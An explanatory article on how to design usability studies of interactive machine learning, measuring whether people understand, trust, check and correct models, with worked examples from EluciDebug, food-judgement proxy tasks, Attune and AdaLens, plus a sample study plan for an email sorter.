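# Usability studies of interactive machine learning: measuring whether people understand, trust, check and correct a model

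## What an interactive machine-learning system is and what a study of one has to find out

Interactive machine learning is machine learning in which a person repeatedly inspects a model's behaviour, gives feedback and sees the model change. A model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, such as a spam filter that has learned from old mail which words tend to appear in junk. The person teaching it usually knows the subject (music, medicine, their own inbox) but need not know how the model works. Usability studies have people use such a system and measure whether they understand the model, trust it in the right cases, notice its errors and succeed in changing it as they intended.

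"Human-in-the-loop system" is a wider term for any system whose operation includes human input or approval, whether or not the model learns from it. For example, a clerk might approve each payment that a fraud detector flags, without the detector learning from those decisions. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) limits interactive machine learning to systems that a person is consciously trying to improve, which excludes a website that rearranges itself in response to its visitors' clicks.

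### The loop, in one example

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built a prototype called EluciDebug. It looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. At the start it has five labelled messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones. One turn of the loop goes like this:

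1. The screen lists messages with the model's predicted folder and its confidence, and displays the words behind each prediction.
2. The user reads a message and decides whether the prediction is right.
3. The user gives feedback, either by putting the message in the correct folder or by dragging a bar that makes a word count for more or less.
4. The model recalculates at once.
5. The user looks again. Arrows mark the numbers that rose or fell, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has just flipped.

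The arithmetic underneath is simple enough to follow by hand. For each folder, the classifier multiplies the folder's share of all labelled messages by the probability of each word in the new message, given that folder. The folder with the larger product wins. The word probability is

(F + p) / (sum of F + p over all words),

where F counts the word's occurrences in that folder's labelled messages and p is a smoothing number, normally 1, which keeps an unseen word from turning the whole product into zero. Dragging a word's bar upwards raises p.

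In an invented example, the folders are the same size, and "season" has a probability of (1 + 1)/100, or 2%, in hockey and (3 + 1)/100, or 4%, in baseball. A message in which "season" is the only known word goes to baseball, with a confidence of two thirds. If the user drags the hockey bar until p is 7, the hockey probability becomes (1 + 7)/106, about 7.5%, and the message moves to hockey with a confidence of about 65%. Every other message whose only known word is "season" moves too, including any that are really about baseball. Relabelling changes F instead, but it also changes the folder's share of labelled messages, which shifts every prediction a little.

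The idea of giving this loop to ordinary users is much older than EluciDebug. Fails and Olsen (2003), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, proposed that users train a classifier, view its classifications and correct them. Their tool, Crayons, let people with no machine-learning background mark parts of an image with brushstrokes and see the new classification straight away. In the older way of working, specialists adjusted the model for the user. Amershi and colleagues describe a project on protein structures in which the specialists produced a grouping, met the biochemists, heard complaints such as "this cluster is too small", and adjusted the settings before the next meeting. Interactive updates, by contrast, are fast and small, and each changes one aspect of the model.

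### Forms of control

Labelling was still the most common kind of input when Amershi and colleagues surveyed the field, but people offer many other kinds when they are allowed to. In one experiment they describe, researchers showed people paper mock-ups of an email classifier and let them give feedback in any form. The roughly 500 responses included suggestions for new features, changes to the weight of existing ones, and changes to the information the classifier extracted from the text. Language models and agents (systems that carry out a task over several steps) have since added other controls.

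| Control | What the person does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Assigns or corrects the category of an example | The model, once it retrains |
| Feature weights | Raises or lowers the influence of a word or other feature | The model |
| Rules and constraints | States a condition, such as "keep these two items apart" | The model, if the learning method enforces the rule; only the outputs, if a filter applies it afterwards |
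| Demonstrations | Performs the behaviour, such as a gesture paired with a sound | The model, once it trains on the demonstration |
| Prompts | Writes an instruction in words | The outputs produced under that instruction |
| Sliders on internal components | Turns part of a neural network's internal activity up or down | All outputs while the setting stands; the learned parameters usually stay as they were |
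| Edits to an agent's plan | Alters a step before the agent carries it out | That one run |

The right-hand column matters for the design of a study. If the control changes the model, the researcher has to test the model on cases the user never touched, because fixing some cases can make others worse. If it changes one output, the researcher mainly has to judge the quality of that output. The distinction is not fixed, since a saved prompt acts on thousands of outputs, and a developer who collects plan edits and later trains on them has turned a one-off control into a change to the model. *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* (Dudley and Kristensson, 2018) also separates direct changes to a model, through its parameters, from indirect ones, through relabelled or added data. Indirect changes are harder for a user to foresee.

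### Four outcomes that come apart

Comprehension means that a person can tell what the model will do with a new input, and why. Trust is an attitude, the person's belief that they can depend on the system. Researchers distinguish it from reliance, which is whether the person accepts, changes or rejects an output. Validation means that the person checks whether a model or an output is right. Correction means changing the model's behaviour to remove a fault, and steering is the broader term for changing it towards any goal.

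In the mail sorter, these can easily occur separately. A hockey fan who opens a misfiled message can see that it belongs elsewhere without knowing that the sorter counts words, which is validation without comprehension. A user who understands that the sorter relies on ten words from ten messages has good reason not to trust it, but cannot correct it if the screen offers no way to change those words. Another user trusts the sorter because it did well last week, and has stopped opening the folders. A patient user can label two hundred messages in a row, improve the sorter a great deal, and still be unable to say which of its remaining predictions are wrong.

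The EluciDebug experiment shows something like this last case in real data. Kulesza and colleagues gave 40 people the full prototype and 37 people a stripped version, with no explanations and no word controls, in which they could only label messages. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. Afterwards they explained how a similar classifier would sort twelve short messages, for up to 24 points. Users of the full version averaged 15.8 and the label-only group 10.4. The full version also produced better classifiers, with an average F1 score of 0.85 against 0.77. (F1 combines precision, the share of messages placed in a folder that belong there, with recall, the share of that folder's messages that the classifier found. It runs from 0 to 1.)

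So far, understanding and correction go together, but EluciDebug's classifier used only a short list of words, ten at the start. When Kulesza and colleagues ran an offline analysis using every word in the messages people had labelled, the order of the groups reversed. The label-only group scored 0.94 and the other group 0.87. The label-only group had labelled an average of 182 messages each, against 47, so the people who understood less had supplied more training material. No participant used these all-words classifiers, so the result reflects the value of their labels and not what they experienced. Still, the two analyses together make it hard to treat comprehension as a stand-in for correction. Across all 77 people, the comprehension score was only weakly correlated with the classifier's F1, at 0.28. Most people in both groups failed every question about the effect of folder size, although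 each label they added changed a folder's size.

During the comprehension test, users of the full version had a sheet of paper showing important words, much like the display in the prototype. The other users had no such sheet, which may explain some of the five-point difference between the groups.

A robot study by Cakmak and colleagues, which Amershi and colleagues summarise, found a similar trade-off. The robot learned faster when it chose its own questions, but the stream of questions annoyed its teachers, and their understanding of how it learned got worse. Some said they had lost track of what they were teaching.

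### Why ordinary usability scores do not settle the matter

The System Usability Scale, which John Brooke devised in 1986, is the best-known general measure of ease of use. Users rate their agreement with ten statements about things such as how complex or cumbersome a system is, and their answers are converted to a score from 0 to 100. A high score matters because people abandon tools that irritate them, but none of the ten statements concerns whether the model is right or whether the user could tell. A mail sorter would score very well if its owner was happy with it, even if the owner never opened the folders to check how the mail had been sorted.

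Other ratings have the same limitation. In the EluciDebug study, people rated the full version as more helpful (4.8 against 4.3 on a six-point scale), and Kulesza and colleagues found no difference in perceived workload. Neither result shows that the ranking of the classifiers depended on how many words went into them. Amershi and colleagues report that 89 percent of participants liked a tool for refining film recommendations with requests such as "Like this, but less violent". That is good evidence that people want this kind of control, but it doesn't show whether they found better films.

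Task time is hard to interpret for a different reason. Training a model has no natural end. Dudley and Kristensson contrast it with designing a machine part on a computer, where the task is finished once the user has specified the whole part. A user can always give a classifier another label, so someone who stops after five minutes may have worked efficiently or may have missed the errors. Action counts can also mislead. Amershi and colleagues report that adding an undo function and a history display to CueFlik, an image classifier that users train with examples, led people to better final models in the same amount of time but with more actions. A study that treated extra actions as inefficiency would have rated the better design lower.

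### The basic parts of a study design

Most studies compare two versions of a system. In a between-subjects comparison each person uses one version, and in a within-subjects comparison each person uses both. Random assignment means that chance decides who gets which version (or, within subjects, which version comes first), so that keener or more experienced people don't end up mostly in one group. The EluciDebug study was between-subjects, but Kulesza and colleagues do not report how they assigned people to groups. The full version also added both explanations and word controls, so the experiment can measure only their combined effect.

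Within-subjects designs compare each participant with themselves, so they need fewer people for the same statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. Their weakness is that participants remember what they have already done. Dudley and Kristensson point out that a machine-learning researcher can run a dozen algorithms on one dataset, but a person cannot unlearn a problem before trying it again. Researchers partly get round this by varying the order of the versions and using different material for each. Kulesza and colleagues took a similar precaution by using messages about space and medicine in their tutorial, so that nobody could practise on hockey.

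The researcher also needs known right answers to score validation or correction. The hockey and baseball messages came from a public collection of newsgroup posts, so each post's label was the group it appeared in. This is convenient but makes the study somewhat less realistic, because many people want a model of a private idea, such as which mail matters to them. Dudley and Kristensson note that perhaps only that person can judge whether such a model is any good.

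A study has to test the model against right answers for held-out data, which are examples that the model has not trained on and the participant has not used to correct it. Otherwise a model can score well by reproducing the labels it received. Kulesza and colleagues do not describe the messages on which they calculated F1. If those included messages that participants had labelled themselves, the label-only group would have had an advantage, because it had almost four times as many labels, and the 0.94 would partly reflect that advantage.

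Even a carefully designed study has to deal with co-adaptation, in which the user and the model change in response to each other. The clearest cases in Amershi and colleagues come from Wekinator, a system for building musical instruments that respond to gestures. Students who trained it learned to give cleaner examples, and some of them changed their goals to suit what the model could manage. A professional cellist who tried to teach it her bowing discovered that her articulation was less precise than she had thought. Because a good final instrument depends on both the algorithm and the player, its quality doesn't measure either one alone. If a student has given up the original goal, a high satisfaction rating will hide that. One remedy is to have participants write down what they want before they start, and to score the result against that as well as what they say at the end.

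### The legal reason to measure

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives developers a practical reason to care about these questions. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do, interpret their output correctly, override that output and stop the systems. Understanding and interpretation require comprehension, and a sensible override depends on validation, because the overseer must first notice that something is wrong. The list does not include correcting the model, and rejecting one bad output leaves the model unchanged. Article 14 sets no test or passing score for any of the listed abilities.

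The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act's timetable. Its recitals give the late preparation of technical standards as one of the reasons. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, an explainer on an independent site, sets out the new dates. The high-risk duties move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. The Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Counting from October 2026, the maker of a hiring tool has about fourteen months to find out whether the people overseeing the tool can do what Article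 14 describes.

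## Setting up the study: format, task, model and comparison

A claim such as "the tool helps experts fix the model" is too vague to test. The researcher must first decide who counts as an expert, what they will fix, how to score the result, and what to compare the tool with. For the mail sorter, a testable question might be "Do daily email users with no training in machine learning end up with a more accurate sorter after 25 minutes if they can adjust word weights as well as label messages?" This specifies a user, a task, an outcome and a comparison, and changing any of them could change the answer.

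A study's result can depend on the task. ReGroup is a tool that learns which of a user's contacts belong together in a social-network group. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton, 2018) describes a test in which twelve people built groups both with ReGroup and by ordinary searching. Searching worked well for small groups, and ReGroup worked best for large and varied ones.

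### Five formats

In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking as they use the tool. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) used this format in *Who's Keeping Score?* to evaluate Attune, a system in which a language model scores text records (for example, injured patients from 1 to 4 for severity) and the user adjusts the scoring. Eight experts from healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation each spent 35 to 40 minutes on one scoring task.

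Asking participants to think aloud can reveal the reasoning behind their confidence, which a questionnaire rating would not record. Some participants added a scoring criterion of their own, saw that no record met it, and felt reassured that Attune's list of criteria was complete, although one unmet criterion is weak evidence of that.

The Attune sessions show how these experts steered. They spot-checked records, went over the criteria once, and spent most of their remaining actions adjusting scores. On average, they rated both the quality of the scores and their own sense of control at 4.0 out of 5. But everyone used the same version of Attune, so the sessions cannot show whether these experts would have done worse by editing a prompt. The sessions also cannot show whether the scores became more accurate, because participants scored only three to eight records each and picked those records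 themselves. Chopra and colleagues had a good reason to use one version and one task per person, since people carry a refinement strategy from one condition into the next.

In pair analytics, someone who knows the tool operates it while a domain expert says what to look for. A doctor can then direct an analysis of patient records without learning the menus, and the conversation gives the researcher a fairly natural record of the doctor's reasoning. The format can show whether the tool can answer questions that matter to doctors, but not whether a doctor could use it alone, and a skilled operator may work around problems in the interface without anyone noticing. It helps if the operator carries out requests and explains the options but does not suggest interpretations.

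A controlled laboratory study is the usual way to find out whether a feature causes a difference. The researcher assigns versions at random and keeps the task, time and equipment the same. This normally requires a short task with a known answer, which makes the work less realistic but also lets the researcher compare participants. Boukhelifa and colleagues made such a comparison using EvoGraphDice, a tool that searches for revealing two-dimensional views of data with many columns. The user scores scatterplots from one to five, and an evolutionary algorithm uses the scores to combine columns into new plots. The researchers made an artificial dataset in which a curve linked two of five columns and the rest was noise, and asked people to find a view that showed the pattern. Users with a more consistent strategy reached an answer faster on average. The researchers did not assign participants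 to strategies, however, so abler participants may have been both faster and more consistent.

Online experiments can use the same random assignment with far more people, but the researcher can't see why someone clicked, and training has to be brief. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two online experiments that took people 7 and 10 minutes on average. People could judge photographs of food in that time, but they could hardly have learned to train a classifier.

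In a field deployment, people use the tool in their own work for weeks or months. This is the best way to learn whether they keep using it after the first interest has worn off, and what they do when nobody is sitting beside them. However, participants have different data and interruptions, and often nobody knows the right answers. Privacy can also be an obstacle. *Challenges in Evaluating Interactive Visual Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues, 2020), a report on a 2019 workshop, gives the example of people who want to build a model from their own health data. Evaluators may not have access to that data and have to use another dataset, which makes the results less relevant to those users.

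### What the AdaLens sessions support

Many evaluations of new tools combine a short guided session with a questionnaire and an interview. In *AdaLens*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used this format to test a system that lets an analyst watch and redirect an AI agent during a long data analysis. The system shows the agent's plans and findings on a timeline, and the analyst can pause a plan or click on a finding to have the agent pursue it. Twelve students had a 15-minute tutorial, 15 minutes of set tasks and 10 minutes of free use. They then completed the System Usability Scale questionnaire and an interview.

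The average usability score was 87.08 out of 100, and nine of the twelve participants finished the tasks with only the written instructions. This is decent evidence that students with some experience of data analysis and language models can learn the main operations quickly. Liu and colleagues report no score for the analyses, so we can't tell whether AdaLens improves them.

All twelve students said that AdaLens would suit long analyses better than a chat window, but they were comparing it with other tools from memory, since none of them did the same analysis in a chat window during the study. The set tasks were short for a system designed for long runs. Two students said that steering well meant keeping up with the agent's progress, which would presumably get harder over several hours. Liu and colleagues call for comparative studies with longer runs.

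They also held one-hour think-aloud sessions with two professional analysts who brought their own data. One wanted to know what determined the values in a column called "hot_degree" in a set of tweets. He steered the agent to a formula, based on three other columns, that accounted for about 95% of the variation in "hot_degree", but he did not know how the column had actually been calculated. The session shows that an analyst can steer AdaLens to an answer he finds useful, but showing that the answer is right would require a dataset whose hidden formula the researchers know.

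### Real work and proxy tasks

A proxy task is a simpler stand-in for the task people would really do. Forward simulation, in which the participant predicts the model's output for a new input, is a common proxy in studies of explanations. In real use, people mostly make their own decisions with the model's help. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether the two tasks lead to the same conclusions.

Their participants looked at 24 photographs of plates of food, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgements with four photographs of supposedly similar plates for half the plates, and with a list of the main ingredients it had supposedly recognised for the other half. Both kinds of explanation could contain mistakes. For example, one list had avocados and bacon in place of apples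 and beets.

In the first experiment, the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 were randomly assigned to see the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 to see the recommendation alone, and 18 to work without AI.

People's opinions reversed between the experiments. On the proxy task, 58% put more trust in the AI that showed similar plates, and 62% preferred it. When people made their own decisions, 65% put more trust in the AI that listed ingredients, and 63% preferred it.

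Performance did not closely match either set of opinions. On the proxy task, people predicted the AI equally well with both explanations, at 64%. On the real decision, performance again did not differ significantly overall, but it did when the AI's recommendation was wrong. People then gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar plates and 48% with ingredient lists, even though they placed more trust in the ingredient lists. A design team that looked only at accuracy on the proxy task would have seen no reason to choose between the two explanations, and a team that relied on ratings from the real task would have chosen the one that was worse for catching errors.

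Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort is the reason. On the proxy task, people had to study the AI's explanation to predict what it would do, and they rated the ingredient lists as more demanding. When judging the food themselves, they could skip a tiring explanation and accept the recommendation. This is plausible, but the experiments did not measure how closely people read the explanations.

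The task was not the only difference between the two experiments, because the researchers recruited participants separately and paid them $2 in one and $5 in the other. Each person also saw only about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation. But the researchers repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. I would not conclude from one food task that proxy tasks always mislead, but it shows that a good result on a proxy does not guarantee a good result on the decision.

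In a smaller study by the same team, eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the real decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had on the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made participants pay more attention to them. Graduate students may also differ from online workers, so the cause is uncertain. Either way, it is safer to hold think-aloud sessions separately from the main measurement sessions.

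The right task depends on what the study is meant to show. Having participants predict the model's output is a direct test of whether they understand it, but a claim that people make better decisions has to be tested with a task in which they make decisions.

A study of participants' real work can still begin with an artificial task. In their second study of EvoGraphDice, Boukhelifa and colleagues gave domain experts three tasks in a fixed order. The experts first played a game of finding a hidden pattern, then used the tool to show something they already knew about their own data, and finally explored a research question they had brought with them. The second task is a useful check, because if an expert cannot get the tool to show a familiar fact, either the tool has a fault or the expert needs more training. Each expert had different data, so the discoveries from the last task could not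 be reproduced across participants, but the tasks, their order and the method of classifying insights were the same for everyone. The practice tasks made sessions longer but seemed to make experts more confident.

### Live, frozen and simulated models

A live model generates real responses to the participant and, in interactive machine learning, changes with their feedback. A frozen model is also real, but the researcher prevents it from changing. Studies that use a simulated system are often called Wizard of Oz studies. Researchers script the outputs while participants believe a model produces them.

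A study of whether people can correct a model nearly always needs a live model, whose behavior is difficult to keep comparable across participants. Before building Attune, Chopra and colleagues had twelve practitioners refine a language model's scores through a chat prototype. One of them complained, "Same prompt, same everything, but now I have a different distribution, why?!" Two participants who take the same actions with such a model may see different results, and the experimenter could mistake this for a difference in skill.

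If the model is frozen, every participant can see the same predictions, so the study can compare their comprehension, trust and error-finding. It can't test correction, however, because feedback has no effect on the model. Freezing also makes the experience less realistic, because people who believe they are teaching the system will notice that it never improves.

Simulation gives the researcher the most control. Buçinca and colleagues could place the AI's errors at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23 for every participant. In *Eliciting Model Steering Interactions from Users via Data and Visual Design Probes*, Crisan, Shang and Brochu (2023) simulated a text classifier for film genres to find out how 20 data analysts would want to steer it. They invented its output for 50 films, with some deliberate errors, such as labelling the comedy *Dr. Strangelove* a romance. The analysts could move,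 recolour or resize the marks on a chart, and a researcher acted out the model's response.

Simulating the model can show what people would like to do before anyone has spent months building it. But it cannot show that a real model could respond that way, and a human "wizard" standing in for the model may interpret a vague gesture more sensibly than an algorithm would. Invented errors also need checking. Crisan and colleagues gave *Die Hard* the label "holiday" and the prediction "action", but 60% of their participants considered it purely an action film. The ambiguity helped provoke discussion, but a study that scored people on finding errors would have penalised the majority for a reasonable opinion.

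A live model also raises the problem of co-adaptation. Suppose two people start with the same mail sorter. One spends ten minutes labelling messages about players, and the other raises the weight of "season" for hockey. Their sorters now make different mistakes and display different explanations. A comprehension test at the end would cover two different systems, one of which may be much easier to understand. As with Wekinator's instruments, it is unclear whether to credit the algorithm, the user or the exchange between them, which the workshop report calls the attribution problem. Boukhelifa and colleagues add that testing the parts separately has a drawback too, because insight often comes from the exchange.

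The simplest way to limit the problem is to give every participant the same starting model, with the same training examples, settings and random seed. Their models will still diverge, but the differences will come from what happened in the session.

Researchers studying a language model should also use a fixed version and save the prompts, settings and outputs. AdaLens, for example, ran on two preview versions of Google's Gemini models, which may no longer be available to a team repeating the study later. If a fixed version still gives varying answers, researchers can run the same instruction several times to see how much of the difference between participants could be noise.

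Researchers can use logs to replay a session. In the EvoGraphDice experiment, Boukhelifa and colleagues recorded every user action and the state of the system at each round, so they could compare the scores people gave with those the algorithm had predicted. Researchers can also feed recorded labels into a different learning method, as Kulesza and colleagues did when they retrained the EluciDebug classifiers on all the words. But people react to what they see, so someone who labelled a message because the first model got it wrong might have ignored it if another model had got it right.

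Yoked controls test whether controlling the model adds anything to watching it. Each person who trains a model has a partner who sees the same predictions change at the same moments but cannot influence them. If the trainer can predict the model's behaviour better than the partner can at the end, control probably taught them something that watching did not. Without the partner, the researcher could not tell whether the trainer had learned from making the changes or just from seeing the predictions.

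This design needs more participants, because each model takes two people. The watchers may get bored or be confused about why the trainer made a particular change. They need a task, such as judging each prediction, and should be told truthfully that somebody else is training the model. The analysis should treat the two people as a pair, since a badly trained model affects both.

### What the tool competes with

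The same result can look impressive or disappointing depending on the comparison. In the food decision experiment, people answered 46% of the questions correctly with no AI, 68% when they saw only the AI's recommendations, and 74% when they also saw explanations. Both are large improvements over 46%, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that people and AI together did better than the AI alone, and the hope that they will is the usual reason for keeping a person involved.

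Comparing a new tool with no tool shows whether a tool is worth having at all. Comparing it with the old tool is closer to the choice a buyer faces, but that comparison can easily be unfair. People may have years of practice with the old tool and minutes with the new one, or the old tool may be too easy to beat. The 2018 review describes a video-search system that outperformed an ordinary player with a fast-forward button in a test with three participants. The result is encouraging, but the ordinary player was a weak baseline.

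Researchers can test whether one feature matters by comparing the full system with a version that lacks only that feature. Fewer studies do this than one might expect. Boukhelifa and colleagues describe a photo-editing study that compared a full system with one that lacked visual feedback, slider functions and ordering of results by similarity. Participants preferred the system to more traditional ways of working, but that result doesn't show which feature they liked.

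Comparing an interactive tool with an automated method is a demanding test, because it shows whether the tool makes better use of people's feedback than the automated method does. Chopra and colleagues ran this test on Attune, using simulated feedback instead of participants. They gave the same information to Attune and to GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve its results. The table gives the percentage of records on which each method exactly matched the expert score.

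| Records | Method | No feedback | Example scores | Target distribution | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 patients | Prompt optimiser | 36 | 46 | 44 | 78 |
| 86 patients | Attune | 60 | 63 | 58 | 86 |
| 500 essays | Prompt optimiser | 12 | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| 500 essays | Attune | 18 | 43 | 61 | 58 |
| 500 products | Prompt optimiser | 54 | 54 | 52 | 56 |
| 500 products | Attune | 56 | 57 | 64 | 62 |

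Attune was more accurate every time, and Chopra and colleagues conclude that its steering controls work better than refining a prompt. The first column of figures complicates this, because Attune was already ahead before it received any feedback. Attune compares records in pairs before it assigns scores, and that alone seems to be a better method. The effect of steering is the improvement from each method's own starting point. On that measure Attune did better for essays and products, but the prompt optimiser gained more from all three kinds of feedback on the patient records. (It also started lower, so it had more room to improve.)

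When a user scores an example record, Attune fixes it at that score. With one example per level, four of the 86 patients are certain to be scored correctly. If the accuracy figure includes them, they could account for the whole three-point gain. A comparison of steering methods should therefore report accuracy before and after the feedback, leaving out the records the user corrected.

### Training, order, novelty and politeness

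Participants need enough training that the results reflect the tool rather than their difficulty finding the controls. A fixed-length tutorial keeps sessions comparable, but some people will still be lost at the end. Alternatively, researchers can let everyone practise until they have performed each basic action once without help, and record how long that takes. Every version should get a tutorial of the same quality, because giving the new tool a lively demonstration and the old one a page of text would make the comparison unfair.

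When each person uses two versions, researchers usually counterbalance the order by having half the participants start with version A and half with version B, so that the effects of practice and tiredness roughly cancel out. Buçinca and colleagues did this with the two kinds of explanation. If there are also two sets of messages, the researcher should vary which set goes with which version, making four groups.

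Counterbalancing doesn't help much when people carry knowledge over in only one direction. People who first see which words a mail sorter counts will remember them when they move to a version without explanations, while people who start without explanations have nothing comparable to carry over. The average then understates the benefit of the explanations. For studies of understanding, giving each person only one version is often better, even though it requires more people.

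Novelty can skew results either way, because people may be excited by a new interface for half an hour or clumsy with it in ways that would disappear by the second day. Crisan and colleagues reduced the problem by building their charts in Google Slides, which their participants already knew. Repeated sessions address it more directly, because the researcher can see whether the difference between versions grows or shrinks.

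Participants also tend to be polite, and they can usually guess which version the researcher hopes will do better, particularly if the researcher built it and is sitting opposite them. The team that developed AdaLens also evaluated it, and all twelve participants gave positive overall feedback on its usability. They may well have meant it, but politeness could also explain their answers.

Researchers can reduce the effect of politeness by giving the versions neutral names, such as "version A", and having someone who did not build the tool run the sessions. They can also let participants fill in ratings in private and ask them what they would remove from the tool as well as what they liked. Most importantly, the main outcome should be something that politeness cannot easily improve, such as accuracy on messages participants have never seen.

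### A complete plan for the mail sorter

The EluciDebug experiment did not show whether people benefited from seeing the important words or from being able to change them. The plan below separates the two effects by showing everyone the same explanations. It mainly tests whether daily email users with no machine-learning training produce a more accurate sorter in 25 minutes when they can adjust word weights as well as label messages.

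**Groups.** The researcher groups participants in threes and randomly assigns one person in each set to each role. The first can label messages and adjust word weights. The second can only label. The third is a yoked watcher, who sees a replay of the first person's session and judges whether each opened message is in the right folder, without affecting the model. The number of sets depends on the smallest difference in accuracy the researcher would care about.

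**Posts and model.** The researcher uses hockey and baseball posts and sets aside 400, half from each folder, that no participant will see. Before the study, two people who know both sports read these 400 posts and remove any they cannot assign to a folder. Every participant starts with the same ten labelled posts and the same classifier, which uses no randomness, so identical actions produce identical classifiers. The software logs every action and saves the model after each update.

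**Session.** Each session lasts an hour, and someone who did not build the sorter runs it from a script.

1. For 10 minutes, participants practise on messages about space and medicine until they have used every control available to them.
2. For 25 minutes, the two trainers try to make the sorter as accurate as possible, and the watcher follows the replay.
3. For 10 minutes, with the sorter closed and no notes, participants predict where the final sorter will put twelve new messages and explain why.
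4. For 5 minutes, they see ten more messages with the sorter's predictions and mark which predictions are wrong.
5. For the last 10 minutes, they rate their trust and the ease of use in private, then say what they found confusing.

The questions in steps 3 and 4 come from a separate pool, so the 400 test messages remain unseen. Six other people do a think-aloud session beforehand to find unclear instructions, and the main comparison excludes their results.

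Before the first session, the researcher records the main measure, which is the F1 score of each trainer's final classifier on the 400 messages. The main comparison is between trainers with word controls and label-only trainers. A second comparison, between trainers with word controls and their watchers, uses the prediction test in step 3. For an automated comparison, the researcher trains the same starting model on randomly chosen, correctly labelled messages, using as many labels as each label-only participant supplied. The researcher also retrains every participant's classifier on all the words in their labelled messages, because that change reversed the ranking in the EluciDebug study.

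If the people with word controls produce better sorters, the controls helped with this task in the time allowed. If their sorters are no better but they predict the sorter's decisions more accurately than the people who watched them, control improved their understanding without improving the model. If labels on randomly chosen messages work as well as the label-only group's labels, that group's choice of messages added nothing. If the ranking of the groups changes when the sorter uses all the words, the researcher should say that the benefit depends on the short word list.

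None of these results would show that people can sort their own mail this way. To test that, the researcher could have volunteers use the winning version on their own inboxes for two weeks. Each volunteer would then judge a random sample of fifty predictions, choosing a folder for each message before seeing the sorter's answer.

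## Measuring comprehension: does the user know what the model will do and why

After using a system for a while, a person has some idea of how it works, right or wrong. Researchers call this a mental model. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, a good mental model helps the user interpret and predict what the system does and recognise its limits. Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from people's answers. There are five common tests, and a person can do well on one and badly on another.

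| Test | What the participant does | How researchers score it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's output for a new input | Share of predictions that match the model | Wrong reasons that happen to give right predictions |
| Counterfactual simulation | Sees an input and its output, then predicts the output after a change to the input | Share of predictions that match the model | Behaviour on inputs unlike the original |
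| Mechanism questions | Says what caused a particular output | Points for right and partly right reasons | Parts of the mechanism that no question covers |
| Explaining back | Describes in their own words how the system works | Graders compare the description with the real system | Knowledge that people can use but can't put into words |
| Self-rating | Rates their own understanding | Average rating | Whether the understanding is correct |

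### Two tests of prediction

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether five kinds of explanation help people predict a model. One of their models judged whether an excerpt from a film review was positive. The other judged from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The forward simulation test had four steps:

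1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true answers and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. With the examples out of sight, they predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They went back to the same 16 examples, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the new inputs again.

The score is the change in accuracy from step 2 to step 4.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its true answer, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input. They predicted what the model would do with the altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. For example, the model had rated a review positive even though it said the film "pretty much sucks", and the altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers". One explanation listed "funny" and "moment" as the words that pushed the prediction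 towards positive. Both words were still in the altered version, which correctly suggested that the prediction would not change. Three of six answers to this item were right without explanations, and five of six with them.

### How a test can leak its answers

The most obvious way to leak the answer is to explain the same example that the participant has to predict. LIME, one of the five methods, lists the features that pushed a prediction one way or the other and displays the model's predicted probability, so participants can read the answer off the display. Hase and Bansal identified three earlier studies that used the same items for explanation and testing. Their own forward test used separate items.

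The same rule applies to interactive systems, because if users saw where the sorter put a message during the session, a question about that message only tests their memory.

Participants can also predict a model's output correctly by doing its task themselves. The film-review model was right about 81% of the time, so someone who understood reviews but knew nothing about the model could predict its output equally often. Hase and Bansal prevented this by using equal numbers of the model's right and wrong predictions, so giving the true answer every time would score only 50%. They also required an answer to every question, so that an explanation couldn't look good just because people skipped the items it didn't cover.

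Balancing the test made half its items model errors, compared with about a fifth in ordinary use, so the score doesn't measure how often the model would surprise someone in practice. A researcher who wants that measure as well can use two sets of items, one balanced and one drawn at random from real cases.

Balancing also doesn't remove every shortcut. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave prediction tests to language models instead of people. On several datasets, the language models matched more than 70% of the tested model's outputs when they knew only the task and the category names. Always giving the true answer would have matched 50%, so they must also have matched at least 40% of the tested model's mistakes, presumably because some texts mislead both. People may share some of a model's mistakes too, for example on sarcastic reviews,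 so a study needs a baseline without explanations.

Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1" created another leak. Poché and colleagues made a dummy explanation that just named the category behind each label, and it beat every real explanation method. They recommend including such a dummy as a check. Their test-takers were all language models, so we don't know how much these leaks would help people.

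### The arithmetic of guessing and gain

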